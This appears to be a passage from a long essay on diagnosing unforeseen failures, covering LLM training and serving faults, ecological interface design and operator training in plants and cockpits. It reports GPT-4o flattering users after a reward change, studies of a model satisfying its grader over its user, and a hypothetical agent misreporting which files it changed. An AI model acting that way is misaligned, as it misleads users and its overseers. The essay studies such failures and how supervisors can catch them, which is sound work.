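But a recipe can be wrong for conditions other than those it was made for. In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) found scores as high as 4,800, and more than 25 heads above 100, before the new training began. The scores hardly changed during training. A limit of 100 would have altered a model that was in no danger, so the researchers set a separate limit for each head, based on its scores in the first ten steps. In Reason's terms, using 100 here would have meant misapplying a good rule.

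QK-Norm does not always stop attention scores from growing. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a case in which the scores grew even though QK-Norm controlled the combined size of all the heads in a layer. By changing one thing at a time, the researchers found that Muon let a few heads become very large while the total stayed within its limit. Controlling each head separately solved the problem. To choose this fix, they had to know exactly what the existing safeguard measured.

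Engineers often have to deal with failures they do not fully understand. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, a practitioner's guide, collects examples of loss curves but warns that "very often we don't really understand why certain types of spikes happen". *HobbyLM* (2026) describes a small model whose training froze before the first step at every launch. Training worked after the developers removed some suspicious code and moved to a different cloud provider, but they could not tell which change had fixed it. Changing both at once was reasonable for a run that cost about $1,200, but the next person who follows their fix may repeat an unnecessary step.

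### Faults in the data

Once Marin's model was stable, its training loss shifted to a new level near step 190,000 and stayed there, while its loss on separate test text did not change. An unstable model would probably have done worse on both, so the team concluded that the training text had changed, although nobody had altered the mixture.

The fault was in how the software shuffled the text. It numbered *N* passages and read them in the order

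*p(x)* = (*ax* + *b*) mod *N*,

where *x* counts up from zero. With 12 passages, *a* = 5 and *b* = 0, the order is 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1 and so on, which mixes them fairly well. With *a* = 1, the software would read them straight through, and the subject would change whenever one source ended and another began. Both settings use every passage exactly once, so a check for missing or repeated text finds nothing wrong. As in the earlier example of the short messages, engineers had to compare what the software did with what shuffling is for. Marin replaced the formula with a more thorough method, and the shift did not return.

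A second fault was misleading because leaked test questions usually raise a score, but these apparently lowered it. The model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, but did much better when the questions came in a different format. The team found that some of the test questions had leaked into the training data in that other format, which apparently made the standard format less familiar to the model. The team had already removed the leaked file from its preparation software, but an old copy remained in storage. After the team replaced the mathematics data, the score rose from 55% to 69%, still below the comparable model's 76%, so the leak may not explain the whole gap.

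A data fault may also first show up in what the model writes. In the trial runs for *No Second Run*, the model responded to the single word "deepseek" with what looked like a password for a software service, followed by endless copies of a configuration file. Asked to recommend somewhere for dinner, it instead wrote a multiple-choice question about whether a sentence made sense. The team searched 1,053 collections of training data for these patterns, mostly using AI agents, and traced the first to badly cleaned code files and the second to a set of computer-generated questions. This kind of diagnosis is fairly easy when the output contains a distinctive phrase that people can search for.

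### Three serving faults at once

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that the problem at first looked like normal variation. The cause was three separate faults, which Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes.

| Fault | Began | What went wrong | First repairs |
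|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | A wrong setting made very unlikely tokens likely, so English answers could contain Thai or Chinese characters | 2 September |
| Lost tokens | Late August | The software sometimes discarded the most likely next token | 4 September |

The misrouting at first affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests among servers, and two days later the misrouted share peaked at 16%. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic had no clear way to link them to recent changes, and its engineers did not immediately connect them to the routine change.

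Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because they were not sensitive enough. Suppose a model usually answers 80% of a test's 500 questions correctly. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, four questions are affected, and the model loses only about three correct answers even if it gets all four wrong. Chance alone can change the number of correct answers by nine. The company also did not run its quality tests continuously on the live service, where the misrouting occurred. Claude often recovered from a single bad token, which made the damage harder to see, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

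The complaints were misleading because the faults overlapped. The faults had different symptoms and affected different models, and requests sent through other companies' cloud services were mostly unaffected. An engineer who assumed a single cause would have found evidence against every candidate. Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had identified the causes, 38 days after the first fault began, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

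Explaining the lost tokens took the most knowledge. To write each word, the serving software keeps the most likely tokens and picks one at random. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the processor, converted some steps to 32 bits to make them faster. Probabilities of 0.3004 and 0.3010 are equal when rounded to 16 bits but different in 32, so two steps could identify different tokens as the most likely, and the software sometimes lost the most likely token.

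In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for dropped tokens. The following August, they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had accidentally been hiding a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, and removing it exposed that fault. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on what ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time.

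To repair the fault, the engineers had to understand how the compiler changed their arithmetic. They switched to the exact method, which had become fast enough to use. They never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but they undid the change there as a precaution. They could stabilise that model without a confirmed diagnosis because they still had an earlier version of the software.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its programming tool seem less capable in spring 2026. One was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, after a user had been away for an hour, but it kept deleting reasoning at every turn, so the model continued to act with less and less record of why. The fault passed human and automatic reviews, and two unrelated experiments hid it when engineers tried to reproduce it, so they took more than a week to find the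 cause. Another change was an instruction to keep answers short. Earlier tests had shown no harm, but when engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop.

### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions, which researchers call sycophancy. Unlike Anthropic's faults, this fault came from what the model had learned, and the serving software was working normally.

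OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The new model did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone. With no test for sycophancy to support their impression, OpenAI decided to trust the user trial.

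The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main reward counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, even if nobody meant to reward flattery.

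The user trial was a poor check on this reward because it partly measured the same thing. If people approve of flattery, the reward and the trial will both favour a flattering model, so their agreement adds little evidence. The testers were useful because they compared how the model behaved with how they thought it should behave.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could take these steps without knowing which change was responsible.

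The explanation is still uncertain. OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and said that each change "may have played a part". To separate their effects, it could have trained several versions of the model, each without one of the changes, and compared how much they flattered people, but it does not report having done so. Even that experiment would have shown only which change made the model sycophantic, not what had changed in its parameters. OpenAI could reverse the update, but it could not locate the flattery in the model and remove it.

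### The goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI investigated a strange habit in its models. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI looked into the increase but was not alarmed. When the habit grew stronger in a later model, investigators found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. This setting accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other responses. The mentions should have been spread more evenly if the model had simply been picking up a fashion from the internet.

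The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which could have explained the model's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins without any fault in training. The investigators therefore compared answers to the same task with and without these creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers that mentioned them. As the habit grew under the Nerdy instructions, it also grew in nearly the same proportion without them. Some of the model's answers had probably become training examples for later models, which would have spread the habit further.

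The comparison is convincing evidence that the reward caused the habit, but it explains less about why a habit learned under one set of instructions appeared under others. OpenAI removed the reward for future models. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause, so OpenAI told it not to mention goblins when running in the company's programming tool.

A model's aims are harder to measure than how often it uses an odd word. In separate research, OpenAI taught a model that the program grading its work favored a certain style of code. If the model then adopts that style, it may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may have inferred that the user wants that style too. The researchers therefore taught it that the grader favored the opposite of what the user wanted, so that its choice would show which of them it was following.

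### What companies choose to publish

Most of these accounts come from the companies whose systems failed, and the companies decide what to include. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic as writing, "We don't typically share this level of technical detail about our infrastructure". Anthropic made an exception in September 2025 because many users had noticed the problem. Companies may never publish failures that nobody outside noticed or that they could not explain, so the published cases probably make diagnosis look more successful than it is.

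A company also has an interest in which explanation people accept. In 2025 Anthropic denied ever reducing the quality of its models because of high demand. After the trouble in 2026, it responded to accusations that it had not been open with users by saying it had documented the technical causes in full (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders cannot check this without the company's internal records. They can check more of what Marin and the K2-Horizon team say, because both publish the logs of their training runs, including failed attempts.

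## Displays designed for unanticipated failures

In several of the training and serving failures, people found the fault by making a comparison that no screen showed. OpenAI's investigators, for example, had to compare how a reward scored answers with and without goblins. Someone with a good system model can think of such a comparison, but this takes time. Ecological interface design builds some of these comparisons into displays in advance, so that even a fault nobody foresaw looks wrong.

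### Relations as well as readings

Traditional control rooms give each sensor its own meter. Vicente and Rasmussen, who developed the ecological method, illustrate the drawback by imagining someone tying a shoelace by typing commands to two robotic arms. The person cannot see the shoe and relies on 15 meters showing the positions of the arms, the laces and the shoe. Even if every meter were accurate, the person would struggle to notice that a lace had snapped.

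The word "ecological" comes from the psychologist James Gibson's work on how people perceive their surroundings and act in them. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driver who sees a "field of safe travel" on the road ahead and can steer through it without measuring distances and speeds. Power plant operators can't see energy flowing through the plant, so designers have to draw it on the display.

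Vicente and Rasmussen give designers three principles:

1. Use the abstraction hierarchy to decide what to display, so that the screen includes the system's purposes and balances as well as its equipment.
2. Draw the relations between quantities as shapes, so that operators can see them without calculating.
3. Let operators act directly on the display, for example by dragging a valve's marker to a new setting.

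The display should support skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design* (Rasmussen and Vicente, 1988) adds that it should not force people to think at a higher level than the task requires. An operator can follow a moving marker to make a routine adjustment, and use the same picture to reason about the plant when no rule fits. If these aims conflict, Vicente and Rasmussen would make routine work a little harder to support reasoning better, because the risk of disaster is greatest when people have to reason.

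### A leak with no alarm

The most useful relations for a display are those that hold whatever goes wrong. Water does not appear or vanish, so for any tank

change in volume = inflow − outflow.

If the readings seem to break this rule, either water is going somewhere the instruments do not cover or an instrument is wrong.

In the earlier example of the leaking tank, a controller hides a leak that grows by one litre a minute every hour. After three hours, the inflow is 13 litres a minute, the outflow to the plant is 10 and the level is steady. Each reading is normal, but they cannot all be right unless water is escaping. Without a leak, the tank would have gained about 30 litres in the last ten minutes, but it has gained none.

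A display of this balance can reveal the leak early. Suppose each flow meter may be wrong by up to 0.2 litres a minute, so the two together could show a gap of 0.4 when there is no leak. In the worst case, the errors hide 0.4 litres a minute of a real leak, and the gap does not pass 0.4 until the leak reaches 0.8, after 48 minutes. The operator then has more than 13 hours before the tank has lost the 480 litres the plant can tolerate, compared with nine hours after an alarm on high inflow and four if the operator waits for the level to fall.

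Vicente and Rasmussen draw the balance as a funnel. The width of the top shows the inflow, the width of the bottom the outflow, and the slope of the side how fast the level should be changing. On the leaking tank's display, the top is wider than the bottom, so the operator expects the level to rise, but can see that it isn't. This works even if nobody thought of leaks in advance, and the same mismatch would appear if somebody had left a drain open.

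A plant with such a display could also have a computer check the balance and sound an alarm. *Ecological Interface Design* (Bijsterbosch, 2015) describes control theorists who want to automate fault diagnosis completely by comparing a system with a mathematical model of it, because they fear that people will overlook faulty sensors. Supporters of ecological displays reply that the model may be inadequate for an event nobody anticipated. The model behind a display may be inadequate too, but a person looking at the display can question the model and try something to test it.

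### The DURESS experiments

Vicente and Rasmussen tested their ideas on a simulated plant called DURESS, in which two pumps send water through six valves to two heated tanks. The operator must keep one tank at 40°C and the other at 20°C while meeting the demand for water from each. The controls take effect after a delay, and heating an empty tank damages it.

The goals also interfere with each other. If a tank holds 100 litres at 40°C and the operator adds 20 litres at 10°C, the temperature falls to

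(100 × 40 + 20 × 10) / 120 = 35°C.

It is therefore best to settle the volume first and then the temperature. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment on a similar system in which most people discovered this after 12 trials.

A conventional display for DURESS is a diagram of the pipes and equipment that shows their settings, the water levels and the temperatures. The ecological display adds the flow through each valve, the balances of water and energy in each tank, and a sloping line that links volume, energy and temperature. On this display, a blocked valve shows up as an open setting with no flow.

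If a tank's temperature drifts, the operator narrows the search for the cause by moving down the abstraction hierarchy. The operator first checks whether the line's slope has changed. If it has, the volume has changed, and the operator looks at the water balance. If it hasn't, the energy has changed, and the operator checks whether the tank is gaining or losing heat abnormally. If the problem is in the heat coming in, the display shows whether it comes from the heater or the incoming water.

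*Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* (Vicente, 1991) compared a display that showed only physical readings with one that also showed functional relations. The participants were novices and people with expert theoretical knowledge of heat and fluid flow. They watched DURESS run normally, develop a fault or behave randomly, then tried to diagnose the event and recall the state of the plant. Recall is a common test of expertise because experts remember meaningful situations much better than beginners, but lose most of this advantage when the details are random.

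Vicente concluded that the added relations can better support knowledge-based behaviour because they more closely match the mental model of a theoretical expert. If that explanation is right, people who lack such a model may benefit less. The test was indirect, since a person can remember the state of a plant without knowing how to bring it under control.

*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports a six-month study in which two groups ran the DURESS II plant, one with an ecological display and the other with a more traditional piping diagram. Participants started the plant up, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with both routine and non-routine faults. Overall, the group with the ecological display detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them faster. Because the study lasted six months, this advantage was probably not just a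 novelty effect. But individuals differed substantially, so the better average does not guarantee that a particular operator will cope with a fault.

DURESS is far smaller than a real plant, but there is some evidence from larger systems. In a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant, licensed operators monitored for unanticipated events markedly better with ecological displays than with pictures of the equipment. They did no better on other kinds of tasks. Vicente and Rasmussen also mention that a working nuclear plant had installed a display based on similar ideas. The plant's operators liked it, which is encouraging but does not show that they diagnosed faults better.

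### Learning from the display or leaning on it

A display may improve diagnosis because people learn from it how the system works, or because it leaves them less to work out themselves. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted both. Ideally, operators would acquire a complete and accurate understanding of the plant just by using the display, and they would no longer need to remember how inflow, outflow and volume are related because they could see the relationship on the screen.

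These aims may conflict. If premise 3 is right and people keep their mental model of a system by using it, an operator who reads the balance off a screen every day may lose the ability to work it out. The operator would need that ability if the screen failed along with the plant, as monitoring tools failed along with the system they monitored in one of the STELLA workshop's cases.

Taking the display away would help to show which effect is stronger. At the end of the six-month study, each group switched to the display the other had been using. But the overall advantage of the ecological display does not show which effect is stronger, because people would diagnose faults better with it in either case. Vicente and Rasmussen did not expect the display to replace training. Operators have seldom experienced the particular fault they face, so they also need instruction in how the system works beyond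 the situations they have seen.

### Faulty advice in air traffic control

*Ecological interface design* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017), a study at Delft University of Technology, tested whether an ecological display helps people catch mistakes by automation. The 16 participants were students and staff who knew the display but had never worked as air traffic controllers. They supervised a program that advised them how to keep simulated aircraft apart. They had 30 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice, and if they did neither, the program carried it out.

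Participants could open a circular diagram of the speeds and headings available to any aircraft. Triangles on the diagram marked the choices that would bring that aircraft too close to another. The software calculated these triangles from positions the aircraft broadcast, while the main screen showed radar positions.

In half of the test runs, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one. The error shifted the aircraft's triangle and opened a false gap in the diagram. The program then advised other aircraft to fly through that gap. In each of these runs, three of the program's four pieces of advice were wrong.

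All the participants had the diagram, but eight of them also had explicit links in it between the levels of the abstraction hierarchy. Clicking on a triangle highlighted the aircraft that caused it, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its triangle. In complex traffic, the participants with links were significantly better at identifying the faulty aircraft and explaining its error (*p* = 0.046). In simple traffic the difference was not significant. The group with links also took longer to respond to advice, significantly so only in simple traffic with a fault, but nobody ran out of time.

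These results are weak evidence because the researchers compared two groups of eight on many measures, so a few differences of this size could arise by chance. Bijsterbosch's thesis on the same experiment reports that the links significantly improved detection in both simple and complex traffic. The article's standard may have been stricter, since a diagnosis counted only if the participant could both find the aircraft and explain the error.

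Finding the fault did not reliably lead people to reject the bad advice. The links made no significant difference to how much bad advice they rejected. One reason is that participants could steer an aircraft by hand only after the program had given advice about it. Many accepted the advice just to gain control and then did something else.

Three participants rejected nearly all the bad advice, and two of them had the links. Both had discovered that they could use the links efficiently by clicking on the triangles near the proposed course to see which aircraft each one belonged to. The researchers had deliberately not taught this method. Most of the others pointed at one aircraft after another, which takes longer in crowded airspace. Even people who understand a display may need to learn how to search with it.

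Borst and colleagues see a dilemma in these results. A display that shows all the safe options also makes people more likely to disagree with the one the automation recommends. This is a drawback if the advice is nearly always right and the controllers are busy, but it is part of the purpose if the supervisor is there to catch the automation's mistakes.

### Failed sensors and missing relations

An ecological display depends on its sensors, and a faulty sensor can look like a fault in the plant. In the example of the leaking tank, an inlet meter that read three litres a minute too high would produce the same gap as a leak of that size. To tell the two apart, the operator could close both valves for ten minutes, if the plant can do without the water. The tank would lose 30 litres if it were leaking, but its level would stay the same if only the meter were faulty.

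In other cases, the relation itself indicates which sensor is faulty. *What does an ecological interface look like* (2018) mentions a flight display inspired by autopilots that work with an aircraft's kinetic and potential energy. Suppose an airliner's speed reading drops from 240 to 120 metres a second within a few seconds. To lose that much speed by gaining height, the aircraft would have to climb about 2,200 metres. If the altimeter reading has barely changed, the speed reading is probably wrong. A startled pilot is unlikely to do this calculation, but a display could show the mismatch.

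Leaving out a sensor to save money can remove the mismatch that reveals a leak. If the tank has no outflow meter, software can calculate the outflow by subtracting the change in volume from the inflow. The display will then count any leaked water as part of the 13 litres a minute going to the plant, so the figures will balance however much water leaks. Borst and colleagues describe an experiment by Reising and Sanderson on a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which people diagnosed failures best with both an ecological display and a full set of instruments.

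In an experiment by Burns that Borst and colleagues describe, people detected faults fastest on a display that kept related information fairly separate, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately on the display that integrated this information most. A designer may therefore want a simple alarm to get the operator's attention and an integrated display to help find the cause.

Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that a fault can make a new property important. After a shoelace breaks, for example, knowing its tension would help diagnose the fault, but nobody thought to include a tension meter. Users have to trust that the designer chose the right relations, which is awkward for a method meant for unforeseen events. Vicente and Rasmussen answer that the laws of physics still hold during a fault, and that the original design limits what operators can do about it. This answer is good for a water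 tank but less reassuring for a system whose governing relations nobody knows.

Finding the relations takes a lot of work. *What does an ecological interface look like* treats a thorough analysis of the system as the most important part of the method, and shows that the resulting displays can look very different from each other. Designers also have to choose which decisions to support. Van Paassen and colleagues note that a display for avoiding high ground in the next few seconds must show how quickly the aircraft can pull up, but this information is irrelevant to planning the rest of the flight.

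Cockpit displays for unanticipated failures mostly support steering and planning, because pilots do little diagnosis in flight. After a mechanical failure, a crew reconfigures the aircraft if necessary, watches the remaining resources and finds somewhere to land. Mechanics look for the cause later. When people take over, these displays help them stabilise the system by showing what it can still do.

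### Balances in software and model training

Some quantities in software must add up, though no law of physics requires it. Every request a service receives is answered, fails or remains unfinished. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive each second, of which the service answers 940 and reports 20 as failed. The number of unfinished requests should grow by 40 a second. If it stays the same, the software is losing requests or counting them wrongly. As with the tank, engineers can see the discrepancy without having foreseen the fault.

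This kind of accounting is harder across a whole software system because software, unlike water, can make copies of things. At Bluesky, one request could legitimately trigger thousands of others, so an engineer who sees one trigger 15,000 has to know whether anybody intended that.

The relation may instead be a limit that follows from the system's purpose. For example, a broker should not buy more shares than the customer ordered. At Knight Capital, a display that compared the shares traded with the shares ordered, for each order and each server, could have pointed staff to the eighth server.

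Several relations could play this part in a training run:

- The tokens that the software loads should equal those that count towards the loss plus those it deliberately skips.
- Processors that hold copies of the same parameters should still agree after each update.
- Each group of tokens should have its intended share of influence on the parameters.

The last of these would have exposed the fault in the short-message example. The tenth processor held ten of the 9,010 tokens, about 0.1%, but had 10% of the influence, and a chart would have shown the two shares side by side.

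The rule about influence is a choice, so if researchers decide to give some text more weight, the team has to update the display. Otherwise the display will show a fault where there is none. The team also has to update it when the software changes, which may be every day.

Some failures break none of these relations. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users, the training software could have counted every token and calculated every reward correctly. We know of no equation that an honest answer must satisfy. A display could plot the reward against the judgement of independent testers to show when they diverge, but the testers may be wrong too. Divergence would be a reason to investigate, but agreement would be much weaker reassurance than a balanced tank.

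### Tools for engineers and supervisors of AI agents

Engineers who run software have asked for displays of this kind. In the 2026 appeal to researchers on Surfing Complexity, Hochstein describes how hard it is to move between many dashboards and write special queries during an outage. Hochstein would like tools that take account of the abstraction hierarchy, and dashboards that use "visual momentum", a concept from research on how people find their way through many displays. Hochstein had not yet seen that concept applied to software dashboards.

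One of Hochstein's examples shows why more graphs may not be enough. A service can respond slowly even though the number of requests and the average processor use look normal. Each request may now take more work to handle, and the average may hide one overloaded part. If 19 copies of a program use 40% of their processing power and one uses 100%, the average is only 43%. With a display built on the hierarchy, an engineer could start from the purpose of answering users quickly, go down to the slow function, and then find the overloaded copy.

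Hochstein adds that such tools would have to fit each system's architecture. Hochstein also asks researchers for detailed case studies of how engineers diagnose and contain outages, and worries that without them new tools will not address the real difficulties. Vicente and Rasmussen's method likewise begins with a study of the system.

The Delft experiment suggests that a display for supervising AI agents would need to show information that doesn't come from the agents. Participants could catch the bad advice because they had radar, which was separate from the broadcasts that had misled the program. A supervisor who sees only an agent's own plans and reports has nothing to check them against.

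Suppose an agent reports that it changed three files to repair a fault, but the storage system's log shows changes to five. A display that shows both numbers reveals the mismatch, even if nobody has written a rule against changing extra files. If the display also links each change to the part of the task it serves, the supervisor can see which two files have no stated purpose. The supervisor must still know enough about the software to judge whether the repair required changing those two files.

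## Training and practice that keep people able to take over

A supervisor who spots an unexplained change on a display has to know the system well enough to judge the change, and quiet shifts do little to maintain that knowledge. Training could maintain it, but Bainbridge pointed out that trainers cannot simulate unknown faults and may not know how the system would behave even in faults they can predict. She concluded that training should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Simulators can still help trainees practice for rare events that a trainer knows about but they have never experienced.

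She also thought it made little sense to train operators only to follow instructions, because employers rely on them to notice when a procedure doesn't fit the situation and to work out what to do.

Training can help people retain a routine without preparing them for a new fault. In *The effects of general mental ability and memory on adaptive transfer*, Frank and Kluge distinguish temporal transfer, which is repeating a learned task after a long break, from adaptive transfer, which is using learned skills in a new situation. They taught 33 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant, and two weeks later gave them a task they had not practised. Students with higher general mental ability handled it better, but better memory made no detectable difference. In the researchers' earlier studies, better memory had helped people repeat a learned task. The sample was too small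 to rule out a modest effect of memory on the new task, but the results suggest that testing people on one kind of transfer is a poor way to predict how they will do on the other.

### Manual work and refreshers

Bainbridge's simplest suggestion was to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Some operators do this without being asked. She knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. Regular manual control also keeps operators aware of what the plant is doing now, which an annual course cannot do. But it mostly gives them practice in running the plant under normal conditions.

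Where manual control was not an option, Bainbridge wanted operators to have a simulator. A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behavior of the process. A realistic one is needed only to train fast, accurate reactions.

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, compared three kinds of refresher. They taught 240 engineering students to start up the simulated plant, with 80 learning each of three versions of the task. One was a fixed sequence of 13 steps, one branched depending on a temperature, and one required two sequences at once. A week later, three quarters of the students had a refresher of about half an hour. After another week, everyone tried to start the plant without help. The table shows average mistakes as a percentage of the maximum possible.

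| Refresher | Fixed sequence | Branching sequence | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four more start-ups, with the manual | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| One start-up, presented as a test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Written exercises about the steps | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Students who learned the fixed sequence and had no refresher forgot a lot in two weeks, since they had made only 11% of the possible mistakes in their best run at the end of training. More practice was the most helpful refresher, but the students who got it did four start-ups while the tested students did one, so the amount of practice may explain part of the advantage. In the branching version, the refreshers taken together did not significantly reduce mistakes.

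These results are good evidence that practice preserves a routine, but they provide little evidence about handling new faults, because the students repeated the task they had learned. Ruhr University Bochum (2022), summarising a review of research on complex skills, reports that even minor refreshers have an effect. It also reports that people with more ability, motivation and experience are more likely to retain such skills and transfer them to new situations, so employers may also need to choose operators carefully.

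### What nuclear operators must practise

US rules for nuclear operators combine regular work, lectures, tests and simulated faults. *Subpart F—Licenses*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires operators of power reactors to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision, including a full plant tour, before returning to normal duty.

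Operators must also complete successive training programmes, each lasting no more than two years. They take a written examination in each programme and an operating test every year. The standard programme lists 27 manoeuvres and malfunctions, of which operators practise 12 every year and the rest every two years. They can do much of this on a simulator. A plant may instead get approval for a programme designed around its own training needs.

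The list of malfunctions that operators practise includes small leaks and the behaviour of cooling water at its boiling point, both of which confused the crew at Three Mile Island. A failure that was new to operators in 1979 is now a standard exercise. The list cannot include malfunctions that no one has foreseen, though the rules also require lectures on theory.

Training schedules at nuclear plants can make exercises predictable. According to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, plants typically give different crews the same training or tests in successive weeks. If the first crew tells the others about a surprise fault, it will not surprise them, so trainers may need to vary the fault.

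*What should I do now?*, a report of two field studies, observes that refresher training is well established in aviation and shipping but that the chemical industry has no comparable standard. The researchers tried short refreshers with 24 trainee technicians in virtual reality and with 45 people at work. Both refreshers showed some potential to counteract skill loss, but they covered emergency skills and teamwork that people had already learned.

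### How licensed crews handle complicated accidents

Experiments in the nuclear control-room simulator at Norway's Halden Reactor Project give some idea of how far licensed operators' training carries over to unusual conditions. *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, by Forester, Dang and colleagues, describes a 2006 study in which 14 licensed crews each faced a simple and a complicated version of two accidents.

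In one of the accidents, a tube broke inside a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water. The leak normally sets off radiation alarms. In the complicated version, a steam pipe had broken first and the crews had no radiation readings. *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (Bye, 2018) reports that most of the successful crews worked out what had happened from the plant's other readings, mainly the rising water level in one steam generator. They did not find the right procedure by following the steps that were supposed to lead to it.

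This supports the view that people need to reason from a model of the system when procedures do not fit. It also shows that it is risky to assume a crew has finished diagnosing the problem once it has entered a procedure. Forester and colleagues found that predictions of operators' errors could be too optimistic when they were based on that assumption.

Another Halden study rated how well crews consulted each other, shared leadership and thought beyond the procedures. Crews with higher ratings diagnosed complicated faults faster, but were no faster at diagnosing textbook faults. An annual test made up of textbook faults could therefore miss the differences between crews that matter most in a novel failure.

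Bye also describes a study of American operators in situations that the emergency procedures did not fully match. Several faults overlapped, and some important readings were unreliable. Every crew handled something inappropriately. The study shows that qualified operators can still struggle when procedures leave gaps, but it does not show that their training was poor, because it did not compare kinds of training. Bye notes that training often seemed to matter more than anything else, because crews can learn ways around a bad procedure or display, but the researchers found it hard to separate the causes of a failure.

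### Faults that trainees do not expect

Researchers in the Netherlands tested whether unpredictable practice prepares people better for such gaps. They gave 20 airline pilots about half an hour of simulator practice with engine and rudder failures, in 14 runs each. For ten of them, the instructor announced each failure in advance and repeated it under the same conditions. The other ten did not know what would fail when they first met a problem, and the timing, wind and order of the failures varied.

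The pilots then had to land an aircraft that had lost most of the power in one engine and most of the effect of its rudder. They had practised each failure, but nobody had shown them how to land with both at once. Uneven engine power makes this aircraft roll, and below about 80 knots the controls can no longer stop the roll, so a pilot who slows down as usual to land may lose control. Landing faster or using less power on the good engine avoids this.

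Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Three pilots in the predictable group responded to the roll by adding power, which made it worse.

In another test, the airspeed reading slowly drifted from the true speed. This fault was unrelated to the failures the pilots had practised, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how fast they identified it. The varied practice seems to have taught pilots how power, speed and control are related, which helped when familiar faults combined in a new way. There was no clear sign that the practice made them better at handling surprises in general. The tests came straight after practice, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts.

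During practice, the varied group had taken longer to identify some of the failures. An instructor who judged the methods by how well pilots did in training might have chosen the worse one. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) warns that performance in training can be misleading, because trainees can do well by rote or by using cues that exist only in the training. Instructors who never see their trainees at work may not find out that they were misled.

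More variety in practice can sometimes lead to more mistakes. Landman, Pennings and colleagues (2022), in *Negative transfer of training of suboptimal degrees of variability*, had 76 volunteers learn a video game in which they disarmed three kinds of mines, each with its own key sequence. One group practised one sequence per session, another mixed them gradually, and a third mixed them from the start. When different mines appeared together, the group that had practised one sequence at a time was slowest and made more mistakes in starting the right procedure. But the group that had mixed them from the start made the most mistakes with a new mine, whose sequence combined parts of two sequences they knew. These differences had disappeared a week later.

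The results may differ from the pilots' because the game had no underlying principle to discover. Varied flights could show pilots how speed affects control, while varying arbitrary key sequences mainly made each one harder to learn. If so, trainers should let people learn the basic actions first, then vary the problems in ways that reveal how the system works.

Some exercises also let people watch a fault develop. Flight instructors disagree about whether pilots should deliberately fly into a stall during training, because doing so means ignoring warnings they must normally obey. Landman, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?* Twenty airline pilots let stalls develop before recovering, while another 20 began each exercise with the warning already active. In a later surprise stall, the pilots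 who had watched stalls develop did not react significantly more slowly. They pushed the nose down less sharply than before training and felt more time pressure. They were also slightly better at recognising stalls, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. The exercise did not appear to teach them to ignore alarms, at least in a test on the same day.

Trainers can also teach a technique for responding to any surprise. The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR and the airline KLM developed a simple one for pilots and designed the training to fit into an ordinary refresher session. It may give pilots time to think, but they still need to understand the aircraft to find the fault.

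### Breaking software on purpose

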